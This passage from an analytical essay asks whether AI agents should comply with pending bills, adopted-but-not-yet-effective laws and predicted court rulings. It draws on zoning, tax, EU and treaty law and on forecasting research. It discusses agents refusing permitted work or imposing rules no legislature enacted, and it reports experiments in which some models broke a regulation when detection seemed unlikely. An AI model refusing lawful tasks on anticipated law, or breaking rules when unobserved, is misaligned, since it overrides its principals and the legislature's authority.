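Much soft law will never bind anyone, but a bill before a legislature may become law within a year, and an agent could start complying with it before then. Careful businesses often do this. A carmaker designing a model for 2030 studies the emissions limits proposed for that year as well as the current ones, because redesigning an engine later costs more than designing it to meet the proposed limits now.

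### Slow laws and permanent harms

Legislation takes a long time. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The European Union adopted it in 2024 and has since postponed its duties for hiring software until December 2027. If a faulty tool rejects a qualified applicant in 2026, those duties will come too late to protect her, although legislators recognised the danger years earlier.

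Older law may help her in the meantime. Kolt and colleagues point out that law has fairly robust methods for adapting existing rules to new technology, and the applicant may be able to sue for discrimination. But she can sue only if she finds out what happened, and a court judgment cannot repair some kinds of harm. In August 1980, the British government was about to give legal protection to the Firestone tyre factory, an Art Deco building in west London. The owners had its façade demolished over the bank holiday weekend. No preservation order was in force yet, so they did not break one, and a later order could not restore the building.

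AI agents would make it easier to act before a new law takes effect. An agent could read every bill the day it was published, work out which of its principal's plans the bill would stop, and carry them out first. England's Renters' Rights Act, for example, became law in October 2025, but its ban on evicting tenants without giving a reason started only on 1 May 2026. An agent that managed 20,000 flats could have served notice on every tenant in April. Each notice could have been lawful, but together they would have removed the tenants Parliament meant to protect. An agent that gave weight to the coming ban would have refused to send them.

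### From adopted law to guesswork

The case for anticipation is strongest when a legislature has adopted a law whose duties start later. The law has been validly enacted, its text is public, and an agent can look up the start date. But the start date is also part of the law. For example, Parliament could have made its ban on certain evictions take effect immediately, but it let ministers set the date, and they left the old rules in place for six months. A landlord who needed her flat back for her own use was entitled to rely on those rules during that time. So an adopted law gives an agent a good reason not to rush through acts whose only point is to beat the deadline, but much less reason to comply early with everything in it.

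Once one chamber has passed a bill, the text is fairly settled and has the support of a majority of elected members. The other chamber may still amend or reject it, and *INS v. Chadha* confirmed that one chamber of Congress cannot change people's legal duties alone.

Any of the 435 voting members of the House of Representatives can introduce a bill on their own, and most bills introduced in Congress never become law. If AI agents obeyed newly introduced bills, one member could change the behaviour of millions of agents by introducing one.

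The case is weakest for law that an agent merely expects. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that one advantage of law over morality as a constraint on AI is that legal prohibitions are usually much clearer about what they require. Anticipated law lacks this advantage because the agent has to work out for itself what the rule says before it can comply.

This ranking assumes that the stakes are similar. It seems reasonable for an agent to take a new bill against releasing engineered viruses more seriously than an adopted rule about the size of food labels. But the real reason for caution there is the danger of the viruses, which would be just as good a reason if nobody had introduced a bill.

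### Rezoning and the race for a permit

Some pending law already has legal effect. In American planning law, the pending ordinance doctrine lets a city refuse or delay a building permit because of a zoning change it has not yet adopted. The Florida Senate's *Pending Ordinance Doctrine* (2010) traces Florida's version to *Smith v. City of Clearwater*, a 1980 appeals court decision about landowners who applied for a permit after notice of a possible rezoning. The court held that an applicant is entitled to a permit that the existing rules allow, unless a change that would forbid the project was already pending when she applied. Without this exception, a planned rezoning would start a "race of diligence", in which developers hurry to get permits before the city can adopt the change.

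The Florida court also defined "pending". The responsible department must be actively working on the proposal and have documents that show this, and the city council or planning board must at least know about the work, but the proposal need not have reached the council. An official's remark that a change would be desirable is not enough. The city does not have to tell the landowner about the proposal, but if it lets her spend money on her project without telling her, a court may later stop it from applying the new rule to her.

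That protection, called equitable estoppel, applies when an owner relies in good faith on something the government did or failed to do, and changes her position so much that taking away her rights would be very unjust. In one Florida case, the town of Largo rezoned a developer's land for flats, and the developer spent $379,000 without knowing that the town was considering changing the zoning back. The court did not let the town change it back. Courts are less sympathetic to an owner who knows that a change is coming. In another case, the Florida Supreme Court said that builders who had gone ahead anyway "acted while red flags were flying".

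Many states do not follow the doctrine and instead apply the law in force on the day of the application. As of 2010, the Florida Supreme Court had not explicitly adopted the rule in *Smith*, although several cities had written versions of it into their ordinances.

Pennsylvania's courts developed a similar doctrine with a more public test. A change is pending once the local government has resolved to consider a particular rezoning and has advertised public hearings on it. The state legislature later restricted the doctrine, as the Commonwealth Court's *In Re: Appeal of Jaindl Land Company* (2022) shows. Two companies wanted to build a warehouse on part of an 87-acre site in Greene Township, where the zoning allowed warehouses. In December 2019 the township advertised a rezoning that would forbid them. The companies filed their plan on 14 January 2020, the day of the public hearing, and the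 township adopted the change two weeks later. Its zoning officer rejected the plan, and a trial court agreed with him because the township had advertised the rezoning before the companies filed.

The Commonwealth Court reversed that decision. Under a 1968 state statute, the ordinances in force on the day of filing govern a land development plan, so the date the township advertised the change did not matter. The pending ordinance doctrine still applied to ordinary building permits. An AI agent that treated every advertised ordinance as binding would have abandoned the companies' plan, even though state law protected it.

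### Taxes before the Finance Act

The United Kingdom gives some pending tax changes immediate effect. It once did this without clear legal authority. Thomas Gibson Bowles, a former member of Parliament, then sued the Bank of England for deducting income tax from his investment income before Parliament had passed that year's tax legislation. The Bank had relied on a resolution of a House of Commons committee, and Bowles won because a resolution was not an Act of Parliament. In 1913 Parliament passed a statute giving such resolutions temporary force. Its modern successor is the *Provisional Collection of Taxes Act 1968*.

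Under the 1968 Act, the Commons can pass a resolution that renews, changes or abolishes an existing tax, and declare that the public interest requires it to take effect. The resolution then has effect "as if contained in an Act of Parliament" for up to seven months. It lapses earlier unless, within the next 30 sitting days, a bill containing the change receives its second reading or MPs add the change to another bill. It also lapses if MPs reject the change while considering the bill. If no Act follows, the government must repay what it collected, and if the eventual Act sets a lower rate, it must repay the difference.

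For example, the House of Commons (2025) raised the ordinary tax rate on dividends from 8.75% to 10.75% for the tax year 2026–27 in its Budget resolutions. Someone with £10,000 of dividends taxed at the ordinary rate would owe £1,075 instead of £875. If the resolution had lapsed without an Act, she could have reclaimed any of the extra £200 she had already paid.

The government sometimes needs to change taxes quickly, because a shop that hears whisky duty will rise next month can stock up this month. A UK Parliament standing order therefore lets a minister propose, without advance notice, that tax changes take provisional effect, and MPs vote at once.

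### Directives and signed treaties

European Union directives set a result that each member state must achieve through its own laws by a deadline. In *Inter-Environnement Wallonie ASBL v Région Wallonne* (1997), the Court of Justice of the European Union decided what a state may do before that deadline. A directive on waste gave states until 1 April 1993. In April 1992, the Belgian region of Wallonia issued an order that exempted toxic-waste plants from needing a permit if they formed part of a factory's production process. An environmental group challenged the order, and Belgium's highest administrative court thought the exemption conflicted with the directive.

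Belgium, France and the United Kingdom argued that states could pass conflicting rules until the deadline for carrying out a directive, though the United Kingdom made an exception for rules that would make later compliance impossible or excessively difficult. The European Commission argued that states could not pass any conflicting rules before then. The Court of Justice held that a state was not at fault for not having carried out a directive before the deadline, but that in the meantime it must not adopt measures "liable seriously to compromise the result prescribed". The Court left the Belgian court to apply this test to Wallonia's order by looking at the order's practical effects and how long they would last. A temporary rule, or one stage of a gradual reform, might be acceptable even if it did not yet match the directive.

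The court based this duty on the EU's founding treaty and on the directive itself, which takes legal effect for a state on the day it is notified. The duty binds only member states, so a Walloon factory that used the exemption in 1992 did not breach it.

Article 18 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties places a similar duty on states that have signed a treaty but not ratified it. They must refrain from acts that would "defeat the object and purpose" of the treaty until they make clear that they do not intend to join (quoted in Kritsiotis, *The Object and Purpose of a Treaty's Object and Purpose*). The duty also covers states that have ratified a treaty that is not yet in force, as long as its entry into force is not unduly delayed.

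A state that signs a treaty to return a looted statue and then melts the statue down has plainly defeated the treaty's purpose. It is less clear whether a state defeats the purpose of a landmine ban by laying mines after signing it. The state could still stop when the ban takes effect, but the mines would already be in the ground. States can also quite easily end their duty not to defeat a signed treaty's purpose. In December 2000 the United States signed the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, and in May 2002 it told the United Nations that it did not intend to become a party.

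Each of these devices came from a body with the authority to create it. State courts made the zoning doctrine, Parliament passed the tax statute, the EU's highest court derived the duty about directives from a treaty, and governments agreed to Article 18. The devices are also narrow. The European and Vienna rules forbid states to sabotage a coming law but do not require them to comply with it early. The zoning doctrine and the tax statute can cost private people money, but both give them some protection, through estoppel in Florida and refunds in Britain.

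Where one of these devices applies, it is law in force, so even an agent that follows only enacted law has to take it into account. For example, a British company's payroll agent must use the tax rate in a valid Commons resolution. Where none applies, the devices count against treating pending law as binding, because lawmakers evidently know how to give a bill early effect and usually choose not to. They give some support to a weaker rule, that an agent should refuse to take irreversible steps to defeat a law a legislature has already adopted. Nobody has imposed that duty on private people in general, so a developer who built it into an agent would be making a policy choice.

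### Treaties that governments choose for their agents

Governments could also decide that their own AI agents will follow a text before it binds anyone. *Treaty-Following AI* (Maas and Olasunkanmi, 2025) proposes that states make their promises to each other more credible by building agents that loyally follow instructions but refuse to violate a treaty the states have designated. If two rival states agree not to use AI to attack each other's power grids, neither can easily check what the other's agents are doing, and inspections could expose military secrets. Agents that would refuse an order to attack would reduce the need for inspections, provided each side could verify that the other was really using them.

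The agents would follow the treaty because their governments designed them to, not because international law imposed duties on the agents themselves. The text therefore need not be binding. Maas and Olasunkanmi suggest that states could use a non-binding agreement or a joint statement, which their agents would then treat as hard law. By the same reasoning, two governments could have their agents follow a treaty from the day they signed it, before ratifying it. That would go well beyond Article 18, which forbids only acts that would defeat the treaty.

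This form of anticipation is respectable because the principals have agreed to it, but it can still bypass a legislature. An American president can ratify a treaty only if two-thirds of the senators voting consent. If the president signed a treaty and set every federal AI agent to obey it, the government would follow much of the treaty without that consent. Presidents can often restrain their own officials as a matter of policy, but not where Congress has ordered the government to act. An agent that followed the unratified treaty instead of such an order would be breaking the law.

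*Treaty-Following AI* also suggests a way to reduce guesswork. Because agents can read very long documents, negotiators could include detailed rules that would apply only if a specified technology emerged or event occurred. Legislators could do the same in statutes. An agent that followed such a rule would be obeying a decision lawmakers had already made instead of predicting what they would decide.

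### A hiring tool and a nudification app

The recent amendment to the EU's AI Act shows how the four rules can differ. Suppose that in June 2026 a staffing firm in Lyon asks its agent to prepare a tool for launch on 17 August. The firm built the tool itself to rank job applicants. As the Act stood in June, its duties for high-risk systems would start on 2 August. The firm would have to check its training data for bias, write technical documentation, arrange for human oversight and assess whether the tool met the Act's requirements. But an amendment to postpone these duties was pending. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the amendment came into force on 27 July, six days before the duties were due to start. It moved the start date for tools like this one to 2 December 2027.

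An agent that followed only enacted law would have spent June and July preparing to comply. On 27 July it could have stopped, and the firm could have launched in August without meeting the high-risk duties. Some of the work would have been premature, though the firm will need much of it by December 2027. The agent might also have suggested launching on 31 July, because the Act as adopted in 2024 exempted most high-risk systems already in use before 2 August 2026, unless their design later changed significantly. Legislators wrote that exemption deliberately, so using it does not obviously defeat their purpose, but a firm that rushed out an untested tool to qualify would be acting rather like Firestone's owners.

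An agent that predicted court decisions would have done much the same. A court judging a launch on 17 August would apply the start date in force on that day, so in June the agent would have had to predict what the EU's legislators would do. With the 5% threshold from the kettle example, it could have dropped the preparations only if it was at least 95% sure that the amendment would be in force in time. An agent that followed guidance would also have kept preparing, because guidance might have helped it decide whether the tool was high-risk but could not have changed a date in a statute.

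An agent that acted on the pending amendment would have stopped the compliance work in June, and it would have guessed right. If the vote had slipped to September, the firm would have reached 17 August with an unprepared tool and would have had to delay the launch or break the law. Anticipating legislation can therefore make an agent less strict as well as stricter. The firm had no duty to start preparing in June, so the agent could lawfully gamble on the amendment when it planned the firm's spending, but it could not lawfully launch the unprepared tool in August if the amendment had not yet taken effect.

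The postponement also weakens the argument for complying early with adopted law. In 2025 the Act's high-risk duties were in the strongest category of pending law, with a final text and a fixed date. An agent that started enforcing them against its principals that year, on the assumption that they were certain to apply in August 2026, would have been wrong about the start date by sixteen months.

The same amendment banned "nudification" apps, which use AI to turn ordinary photographs of people into fake nude images, from 2 December 2026. Suppose a developer in the EU asked an agent in September to advertise such an app. The ban had been adopted but did not apply yet, and a court would not have applied it to conduct before December. An agent that considered only the AI Act as it applied in September would have found no prohibition there, but one that acted on coming law would have refused.

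This is close to the strongest possible case for anticipation. The text was final, the start date was less than three months away, and a victim cannot take back a fake image once her classmates have shared it. Even so, anticipation may have added little. The advertisement might already have broken other laws, since France, for example, made it a crime in 2024 to publish sexual deepfakes of people without their consent. An agent with any concern for the people in the photographs would also have refused, regardless of what the legislature was planning.

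### Failed bills and lost arguments

An agent that acts on a bill risks restricting its principal for the sake of a law that never passes, or passes in a different form. When the European Commission proposed the amendment in November 2025, it did not include a ban on nudification apps. It also tied the start of the high-risk duties to the availability of technical standards, with the 2027 date only as a backstop. Legislators added the ban and settled on fixed dates during the negotiations. An agent working from the original proposal would have missed the ban and misunderstood how the delay would work.

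Early compliance can also interfere with the debate over a bill. Suppose Congress is considering a bill that would require every shopping agent to get a website's permission before logging in. Customers who use agents to find cheaper goods have a reason to oppose it. If the agents obey the bill as soon as a member introduces it, many of those customers will stop using them, and by the time of the vote there may be few people left who would notice the loss. The companies that run the agents will already have paid to comply, so they may prefer to see the bill pass and impose the same cost on their competitors. The bill's opponents may then lose even though no one has answered their arguments.

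A trial period can also reveal that a rule is worse than its sponsors expected, and angry customers might write to their representatives. But people need to know why their agents have stopped working, so an agent that acts on a bill should at least name the bill as its reason, even though the customer still wouldn't get her cheaper kettle.

### Obeying in advance

A more serious political objection comes from the historian Timothy Snyder, whose first lesson in *On Tyranny* (2017) is "Do not obey in advance." Snyder argues that people freely give authoritarian governments much of their power, by guessing what a more repressive government will want and offering it before anyone asks. This anticipatory obedience also shows the government how far it can go. One of his examples is Austria in March 1938, where local Nazis forced Jews to scrub the streets as Germany took over the country, and many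 people who were not Nazis looked on. Snyder argues that the Austrians' behavior taught the Nazi leadership what was possible.

AI agents that act on expected legislation could make this kind of obedience automatic. A government might announce a bill to stop newspapers from publishing the names of judges who rule in its favour, even though it lacks the votes to pass the bill and the courts might strike it down. If the country's newspapers all use agents that act on pending law, the agents could remove the names from articles that same afternoon. The government would get what it wanted without winning a vote or defending the bill in court, and it would learn that it could try something harsher next time.

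People usually comply unevenly with a law that hasn't passed. Some editors would remove the names, some would refuse, and the refusals would show others that refusing was possible. A single model used in most newsrooms might make the same choice in all of them. Obeying enacted law already carries a risk of repression, and acting on pending law adds to it, since the government would not need to enact its repressive statutes.

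The objection does not apply equally to all legislation. A factory that stops dumping solvent a year before a ban takes effect gives the government no new hold over its critics. The dangerous laws are those that limit speech, protest, voting or the press, expand police powers, or single out an unpopular group. A developer could tell its agents never to comply with such laws before they take effect, but the agents would then have to decide which bills are dangerous. Legislators do not label their bills as repressive, and supporters of the bill about judges would say that it protects judges from violence. The agents would therefore be making the kind of contested political judgment that relying on law was supposed to avoid.

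### When restraint takes nothing from anyone

Defenders of anticipation can reply that anticipation consisting only of voluntary restraint is not obedience in Snyder's sense. People may always do less than the law allows. A landlord who decides not to evict anyone in the month before a ban takes no right away from her tenants or from other landlords, and a company that declines to build nudification apps takes no right away from anyone. Both can change their minds if the bill fails.

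This reply works when the principal has made the choice, as when the landlord tells her agent to behave as if the ban had started. It is less convincing when the developer has made the choice for her. She loses little if she can choose from a dozen agents and read in advance how each one treats pending bills. But if nearly all of them run on the same few models, and those models follow pending bills, the restraint is not voluntary from her point of view, because she cannot do something that the law allows and no legislature has yet decided to forbid.

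Restraint can also harm the principal when the coming law would close an opportunity. Suppose a government has introduced a bill to abolish a type of visa from January, and a nurse asks her agent in November to apply for one. An agent that behaved as if the bill had passed would refuse, and she might never get another chance. A loyal agent should instead warn her to apply soon. Like Firestone's owners, she is trying to act before the law changes, but she is using the visa for its proper purpose and destroying nothing. An agent that treated every attempt to act before a deadline as evasion would miss that difference.

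The reply fails completely when somebody else has a legal right to what the agent withholds. A supplier's agent that stops a delivery because of a proposed export ban may be breaking a contract. In government, refusing to act is even more likely to do harm. Suppose a welfare office uses an agent to approve housing benefit, and a bill to cut the benefit has passed one chamber. If the agent starts paying the lower amount, it breaks the law in force and withholds money people are entitled to. A British taxpayer who pays a provisional tax gets her money back if Parliament never passes the Act, but a tenant who falls behind on her rent because the agent expected a cut may lose her home before the bill fails.

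## How well court rulings and legislation can be forecast

An agent that acts on predicted court rulings, or on bills it expects to pass, is limited by the accuracy of its forecasts. Most of the evidence on courts comes from the US Supreme Court, which is easy to study because its votes are public. But that court is unrepresentative because it chooses its own cases and mostly chooses hard ones.

### Predicting the Supreme Court

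*A General Approach for Predicting the Behavior of the Supreme Court of the United States* (Katz, Bommarito and Blackman, 2017) tested a statistical model on the Court's decisions from 1816 to 2015. The model predicted each case using only information available before the ruling, such as the subject, the lower court and the justices' past votes. It did not use the text of briefs or statutes. It correctly predicted 70.2% of about 28,000 outcomes and 71.9% of individual votes. In recent decades, always guessing "reversed" would have been nearly as accurate, because the Court has reversed about two-thirds of the decisions it reviews. Over the last hundred years of the data, the model beat the best simple guess by just under 5%.

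The best human forecasters did better. Blackman also founded FantasySCOTUS, a league for predicting Supreme Court cases, and recalls in The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) that its top players got up to 85% right, while an algorithm he built with colleagues peaked at about 70% around 2016.

Newer models have closed much of this gap. Stiglitz (2026), in *The Predictable Court*, trained a neural network on fifteen years of Supreme Court material so that it would learn the sitting justices' personalities and legal commitments. It correctly predicted 74% of votes and 82% of case outcomes in the term that began in October 2024. It predicted outcomes better than the human crowds Stiglitz used for comparison. But a term has only about sixty cases, so the margin of error on that 82% is roughly ten points either way.

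General-purpose models have a less impressive record. In *Predicting the Court*, Stillwell and Harrington (2026) asked GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 to predict every case argued in the following term. They found that much of the models' accuracy on individual votes came from the justices' usual ideological line-up rather than analysis of the case. The models also predicted too many ideological splits, especially in politically charged cases that the Court decided on narrow, technical grounds. Scoring by individual votes can hide this mistake, because a model that predicts a 6–3 conservative win still gets six of the nine votes right if the Court rules 9–0 for the same side.

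An agent needs to predict a court's reasons as well as who will win. In August, the Ninth Circuit could have lifted the injunction against Perplexity on the ground that Amazon had not shown enough urgent harm. A forecast that Perplexity would win would then have been correct, but the agent could not have used it to determine whether it could lawfully buy the kettle. Reasons are harder to predict than outcomes, and few of these studies score predictions of them.

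### Facts written up after the ruling

The forecasts of those Supreme Court cases at least used only information from before the results were known. Many other studies give a model the facts of a case as the court described them in its judgment. The judge had already decided who won when writing that description, and may have chosen and worded the facts to support the result.

In *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction*, Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters in the UK Employment Tribunal, which hears disputes between workers and employers. They used 33,158 claims from 13,253 judgments. For each claim, a model received a short description and a summary of the facts, both extracted from the judgment, and predicted whether the claimant won, lost or got some other result. The team scored the predictions with macro-F1, which has a maximum of 1 and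 gives the three results equal weight so that a model cannot do well by always guessing the most common one. The best systems scored 0.62, and the language model DeepSeek scored 0.54 when given five worked examples. Law PhD students who specialised in employment law, working from the same summaries, scored about 0.51.

The models were given clues that a real forecaster would lack. Reviewers found wording that hinted at the result in about a quarter of the test claims. The team then trained a model only on 200 giveaway phrases, such as "claimant failed to". It scored 0.56, still better than the PhD students.

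Removing those phrases and retraining the best phrase-based model lowered its score only from 0.623 to 0.616. Watson and colleagues conclude that models can still learn something useful from judgments once researchers clean them. That may be right, but it depends on having found the leaks, and some probably remained. A language model searched for them, and a law professor who checked 30 of its classifications agreed with only 53%.

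Forecasting a ruling is always harder for a shopping agent, because it has its principal's account of events and no judge has yet decided which facts are true or which of them matter.

A language model's training data may also include the ruling it is supposed to predict, or a news story about it, in which case its apparent forecast is partly memory. Telling the model not to use that information is a weak remedy, because its answer alone cannot show whether it followed the instruction. *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026), for example, includes a prompt that tells a model to predict a justice's answer without using information from the actual opinion. Testing a model on cases decided after its training ended is safer. Stillwell and Harrington's four models all came out before the term they predicted began, so their original training could not have included its rulings.

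### Models that follow doctrine more strictly than judges

Researchers can also avoid leaked results by inventing a case. *Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran, 2026) reused an experiment that Klerman and Spamann ran on 61 American federal judges. In the case, a passenger badly hurt in a car crash is owed $750,000 for pain and other non-financial harm under Nebraska law, but Kansas law caps such damages at $250,000. The judge must decide which state's law applies. Wyoming courts follow a rule that the law of the place of the accident applies. South Dakota courts use a looser standard and apply the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute, which the experimenters took to mean the state where both parties lived. The experimenters varied the court, the place of the accident and which party seemed more sympathetic.

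The judges reached the expected answer 52% of the time. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro each reached it in all 200 runs. Older models ranged from 50% for GPT-4.1 to 92% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

For a forecaster, the pattern in the judges' decisions is more interesting than the models' perfect scores. Sympathy for one party made no clear difference, but the judges seemed reluctant to apply the cap. They chose Nebraska law, which had no cap, 69% of the time, but the doctrine called for it in only 54% of their cases. A forecaster who applied the doctrine correctly would have predicted 52% of the judges' decisions, compared with 69% for one who always guessed "no cap".

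The judges were not necessarily wrong. They had 50 minutes and no clerks, and Posner and Saran doubt that South Dakota's standard allows only one answer. The judges took part in 2017 and 2018. In 2019 the Kansas Supreme Court struck down the Kansas cap as a violation of the right to a jury trial, so in this one instance the judges' reluctance was a better guide to where the law was going than the doctrine was.

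GPT-5 was deciding the case, though, and a model might do better if asked to predict other people's decisions. *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2026) tested this with GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, on a war crimes appeal that 31 federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. The judges read different versions of the case, in which precedent either supported or opposed the conviction and the defendant either showed remorse or mocked the tribunal. Where precedent supported the conviction, it was upheld by 40% of the judges who read about the remorseful defendant and all of those who read about the other one. GPT-4o predicted that 18 of 25 federal judges would uphold the conviction in both of these versions. For the two versions where precedent opposed the conviction, it predicted 18 and 17.

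These groups of judges were small, and GPT-4o worked partly from summaries because the full documents were too long for it. Newer models do not clearly match judges more closely. When Posner and Saran had them decide the same appeal, Gemini 3 Pro's rate of upholding convictions differed from the judges' by about 60 percentage points on average, compared with 21 for GPT-4o.

Posner and Saran suggest that models learn from their training texts the official story of judging, in which judges apply the law and ignore everything else. None of the judges in the war crimes experiment mentioned sympathy in their written reasons, though it apparently influenced them. O'Keefe and colleagues note in the workshop proceedings that judges often deliberately leave part of their reasoning out of published opinions. A model trained on opinions may therefore not learn to predict judges' decisions, even if it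 learns to write like a judge.

Training on particular judges' behaviour, as Stiglitz did, seems to improve forecasts. But some of what such a model learns concerns the judges' personalities, and an agent restricted to reasons that a court could openly give cannot use that information. The restriction will probably reduce the agent's accuracy somewhat.

### Accuracy and calibration

An agent that uses a probability threshold needs calibrated forecasts, which means that about 5% of the acts it gives a 5% chance of being unlawful turn out to be unlawful. A model can pick the winning side 82% of the time and still be badly calibrated, as it would be if it assigned 99% probability to every prediction. The main Supreme Court results above measure only accuracy, so they can't show whether an agent could safely rely on a 5% threshold.

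Checking an agent's legal forecasts takes many rulings. Suppose an agent rates a group of acts as safe and a court later rules on each of them. If the true share of unlawful acts were 5%, the chance of seeing none among *n* independent rulings would be 0.95 to the power of *n*, which falls below 5% only when *n* reaches 59. So a developer would need 59 rulings without a mistake to be fairly confident that the true share was below 5%. For a threshold of 0.1%, it would need about 3,000. By comparison, the newsletter Legalytics counts 56 signed Supreme Court decisions in cases argued in the term that began in October 2025.

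Published cases also rarely cover clearly lawful acts, because people seldom sue over them. A developer who tested an agent only on those cases would learn how it handles close disputes, but not how often its routine approvals are wrong. A panel of lawyers could judge a random sample of those approvals instead, but the test would then measure agreement with the panel rather than with a court.

General forecasting skill is easier to measure. AI bots and people compete on forecasting sites such as Metaculus, which score their predictions once the results are known.

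Skill in these contests may not carry over to law. The contests need questions that will soon have clear answers, while the ruling on a kettle might take two years or never come. The bots can also find news and other people's estimates about the public events they forecast, but usually not about a private dispute between a landlord and a tenant. Even a bot that matched professional forecasters could be too unreliable for a threshold of 5%.

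### How often bills become law

Most bills fail. In the last complete US Congress (2023–2024), members introduced more than 16,000 bills, and 274 of them, less than 2%, became law. The share of proposals that became law is somewhat higher, because Congress often copies the text of one bill into another. State legislatures pass a larger share of their bills. In 2025 they considered more than a thousand bills on AI and enacted roughly one in ten. In Britain, most government bills pass because the government usually controls the House of Commons, so an agent there could rely more on pending government bills.

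Because few bills become law, a forecast can be accurate but useless. Nay (2017), in *Predicting and Understanding Law-making with Word Vectors and an Ensemble Model*, studied nearly 70,000 bills introduced in Congress between 2001 and 2015, of which 2,513 became law. Predicting that every bill would fail would have been right more than 96% of the time. Nay trained a model on earlier Congresses to estimate each bill's probability of becoming law from its wording and its context, such as whether the sponsor belonged to the majority party. Context was the better predictor on the day a bill was introduced, but wording was better when the model used the latest version of the bill. Using both always worked best.

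Early on, the best evidence about whether a bill will pass is largely who supports it. The wording becomes more informative later, but if it has changed by then, an agent that complied early with the first version will have followed the wrong rule.

A forecast can also fail late in the legislative process. California's SB 1047 would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to write safety plans and to be able to shut their models down. Both chambers passed it in August 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. He vetoed about one in six of the bills that reached him that year, so passage by both chambers still left real doubt about whether a bill would become law. In 2025 he signed a different law on frontier AI, which relied more on transparency and had no shutdown requirement. An agent that started enforcing SB 1047 when the legislature passed it would have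 correctly expected California to regulate these companies soon, but it would have been wrong about the timing and the requirements.

Each of these uncertainties lowers the probability that matters. Suppose a bill has an 80% chance of passing. If it passes, the clause that affects the agent has a 70% chance of surviving unchanged, and if that happens too, the planned start date has an 80% chance of holding. The chance that the agent is preparing for the right rule on the right date is then:

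0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8 ≈ 0.45

The bill will probably pass, yet an agent that complies with it now will more likely than not have some important detail wrong.

### Do models notice whether a rule is binding?

Even an excellent forecaster could mistakenly treat a bill that is likely to pass as existing law. Whether models make this mistake depends partly on why they follow the law.

In *Why AIs (Might) Obey the Law* (2026), whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Download of the Week* (2026), Sachdeva and Kolt gave nine AI models a survey adapted from one that the psychologist Tom Tyler had used to study why people obey the law. The survey covers compliance and four possible reasons for it: fear of punishment, morality, other people's disapproval, and a felt obligation to obey. In the first study, the models answered as if they were human. Their answers mostly resembled those of Tyler's average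 respondent, but the models differed sharply from each other on obligation. In the second, the researchers gave the models a race, gender or other background, which changed their answers a lot and sometimes reproduced stereotypes. In the third, the questions were about tasks that AI systems could actually perform. All nine models' answers indicated almost complete compliance, but some indicated a strong obligation to obey the law and others were closer to neutral.

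An agent's reasons for obeying the law could affect whether it follows law that isn't yet binding. An agent that obeys because it accepts the authority of enacted law doesn't have that reason to obey a bill. An agent that cares about disapproval might follow a popular bill or an industry code as readily as a statute. But the evidence about these reasons comes from a survey, and a model may give law-abiding answers and still break the law when obeying would cost its principal money.

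In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) had twelve models act as a company's purchasing assistant. An employee asked which of five sellers should supply toner. The cheapest seller with an environmental certificate charged $5,200, and the cheapest without one charged $2,800. When told that a state regulation "requires" certified sellers for such purchases, with no mention of a fine, ten of the twelve models chose a certified seller every time. When the models were told only that the state had enacted a regulation "covering" these purchases, the rate of choosing a certified seller ranged from 100% for Qwen 3.5 Flash to 19% for GLM 4.7 Flash. Okamoto and colleagues count the cheaper choice as a violation in both versions. That seems harsh in the second, where the models weren't told what the regulation requires.

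The best available evidence on how models treat binding and advisory rules comes from changing the verb in a regulation. With no fine mentioned, Grok 4.1 Fast always chose a certified seller when the regulation "expects" companies to use one, but only 8% of the time when it "recommends" this. The same change lowered DeepSeek V3.2's rate from 96% to 78%. GPT-OSS-120B chose a certified seller every time with all seven verbs tested. Grok's choices resemble those of an agent that follows only binding rules, while GPT-OSS acted more like one that follows soft law, spending an extra $2,400 of the company's money to comply with a recommendation.

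Some models also reasoned like Holmes's bad man. Gemini 3 Flash always obeyed the rule that "requires" certified sellers until the instructions added that an audit was unlikely and the fine would be $2,400. It then obeyed only 34% of the time, although the rule itself had not changed.

Social pressure sometimes had more effect than law. When the instructions mentioned complaints from local community groups, the models chose certified sellers 94% of the time on average, compared with 69% for the "covering" version of the regulation on its own. The paper is inconsistent about whether the complaints replaced the regulation or were added to it. If they were added, the result shows only that pressure strengthened the regulation's effect.

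The study used 25 runs for each combination of model and wording, so individual percentages are rough. It also covered only one kind of purchase and none of the strongest current models. Similar tests are spreading to other areas of law. *HireWatch* (2026), for example, evaluates models' compliance with American employment law. No published test yet appears to change a rule's status from in force to pending while keeping everything else the same.

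### A test for pending law

The toner experiment would be a good starting point for such a test. Researchers could invent a state and a rule, so that no model had read about either, and tell each model today's date. Only the sentence giving the rule's status would change between versions: in force, adopted but starting in six months, passed by one chamber, introduced last week, or merely recommended by a regulator. An agent that follows only enacted law should insist on certified toner only when the rule is in force. One that acts on pending law would also insist on it in at least some of the next three versions.

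The test should also include a version in which the state already requires certified toner and a bill would abolish the requirement. A model that buys the cheap toner because the bill will probably pass has broken the law, while a model that is merely cautious would keep buying certified toner, so this version would help separate anticipation from general caution. Researchers could also state that a bill has a 10% or a 90% chance of passing, to see whether the forecast changes what the model buys.

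Another control would describe the environmental harm without mentioning any rule. If a model buys certified toner just as often in that version, it is probably responding to the harm rather than the bill. The researchers should record what the model tells the employee as well as what it buys, in case it presents a bill as existing law.

The researchers would need a different case to distinguish a model's prediction of what courts will decide from its own judgment of what the law means. They could write a statute whose most natural reading allows the purchase, and supply several recent rulings suggesting that the state's highest court will read it more strictly. A model would then buy the cheap toner if it relied on its own reading, but not if it followed its prediction of the court's.

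All this would take many more runs than Okamoto and colleagues used. With 25 runs per version, researchers could reliably detect only differences of about 40 percentage points or more. Detecting a ten-point difference would take about 400 runs per version.

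## Which choice makes the AI a lawmaker

An AI purchasing agent that insists on certified toner because a pending bill would require it is imposing a rule on its employer that the state has not yet imposed on anyone. This would be true even if the agent's forecasts were always right, since predicting a rule correctly does not give anyone the power to impose it.

Whether an agent is making law depends on whether it imposes on other people, including its own customers, a rule that no authorised body chose, and on whether such a body can correct the rule if it disagrees. The chance of correction matters because people make small unauthorised rules all the time. A librarian who decides that chewing gum counts as food under the reading room's ban has made a little law, but a reader can complain to the head librarian that afternoon. Correction works only if somebody notices the rule and has a way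 to challenge it, and the agent follows the authorised body's decision.

### Who gains power under each rule

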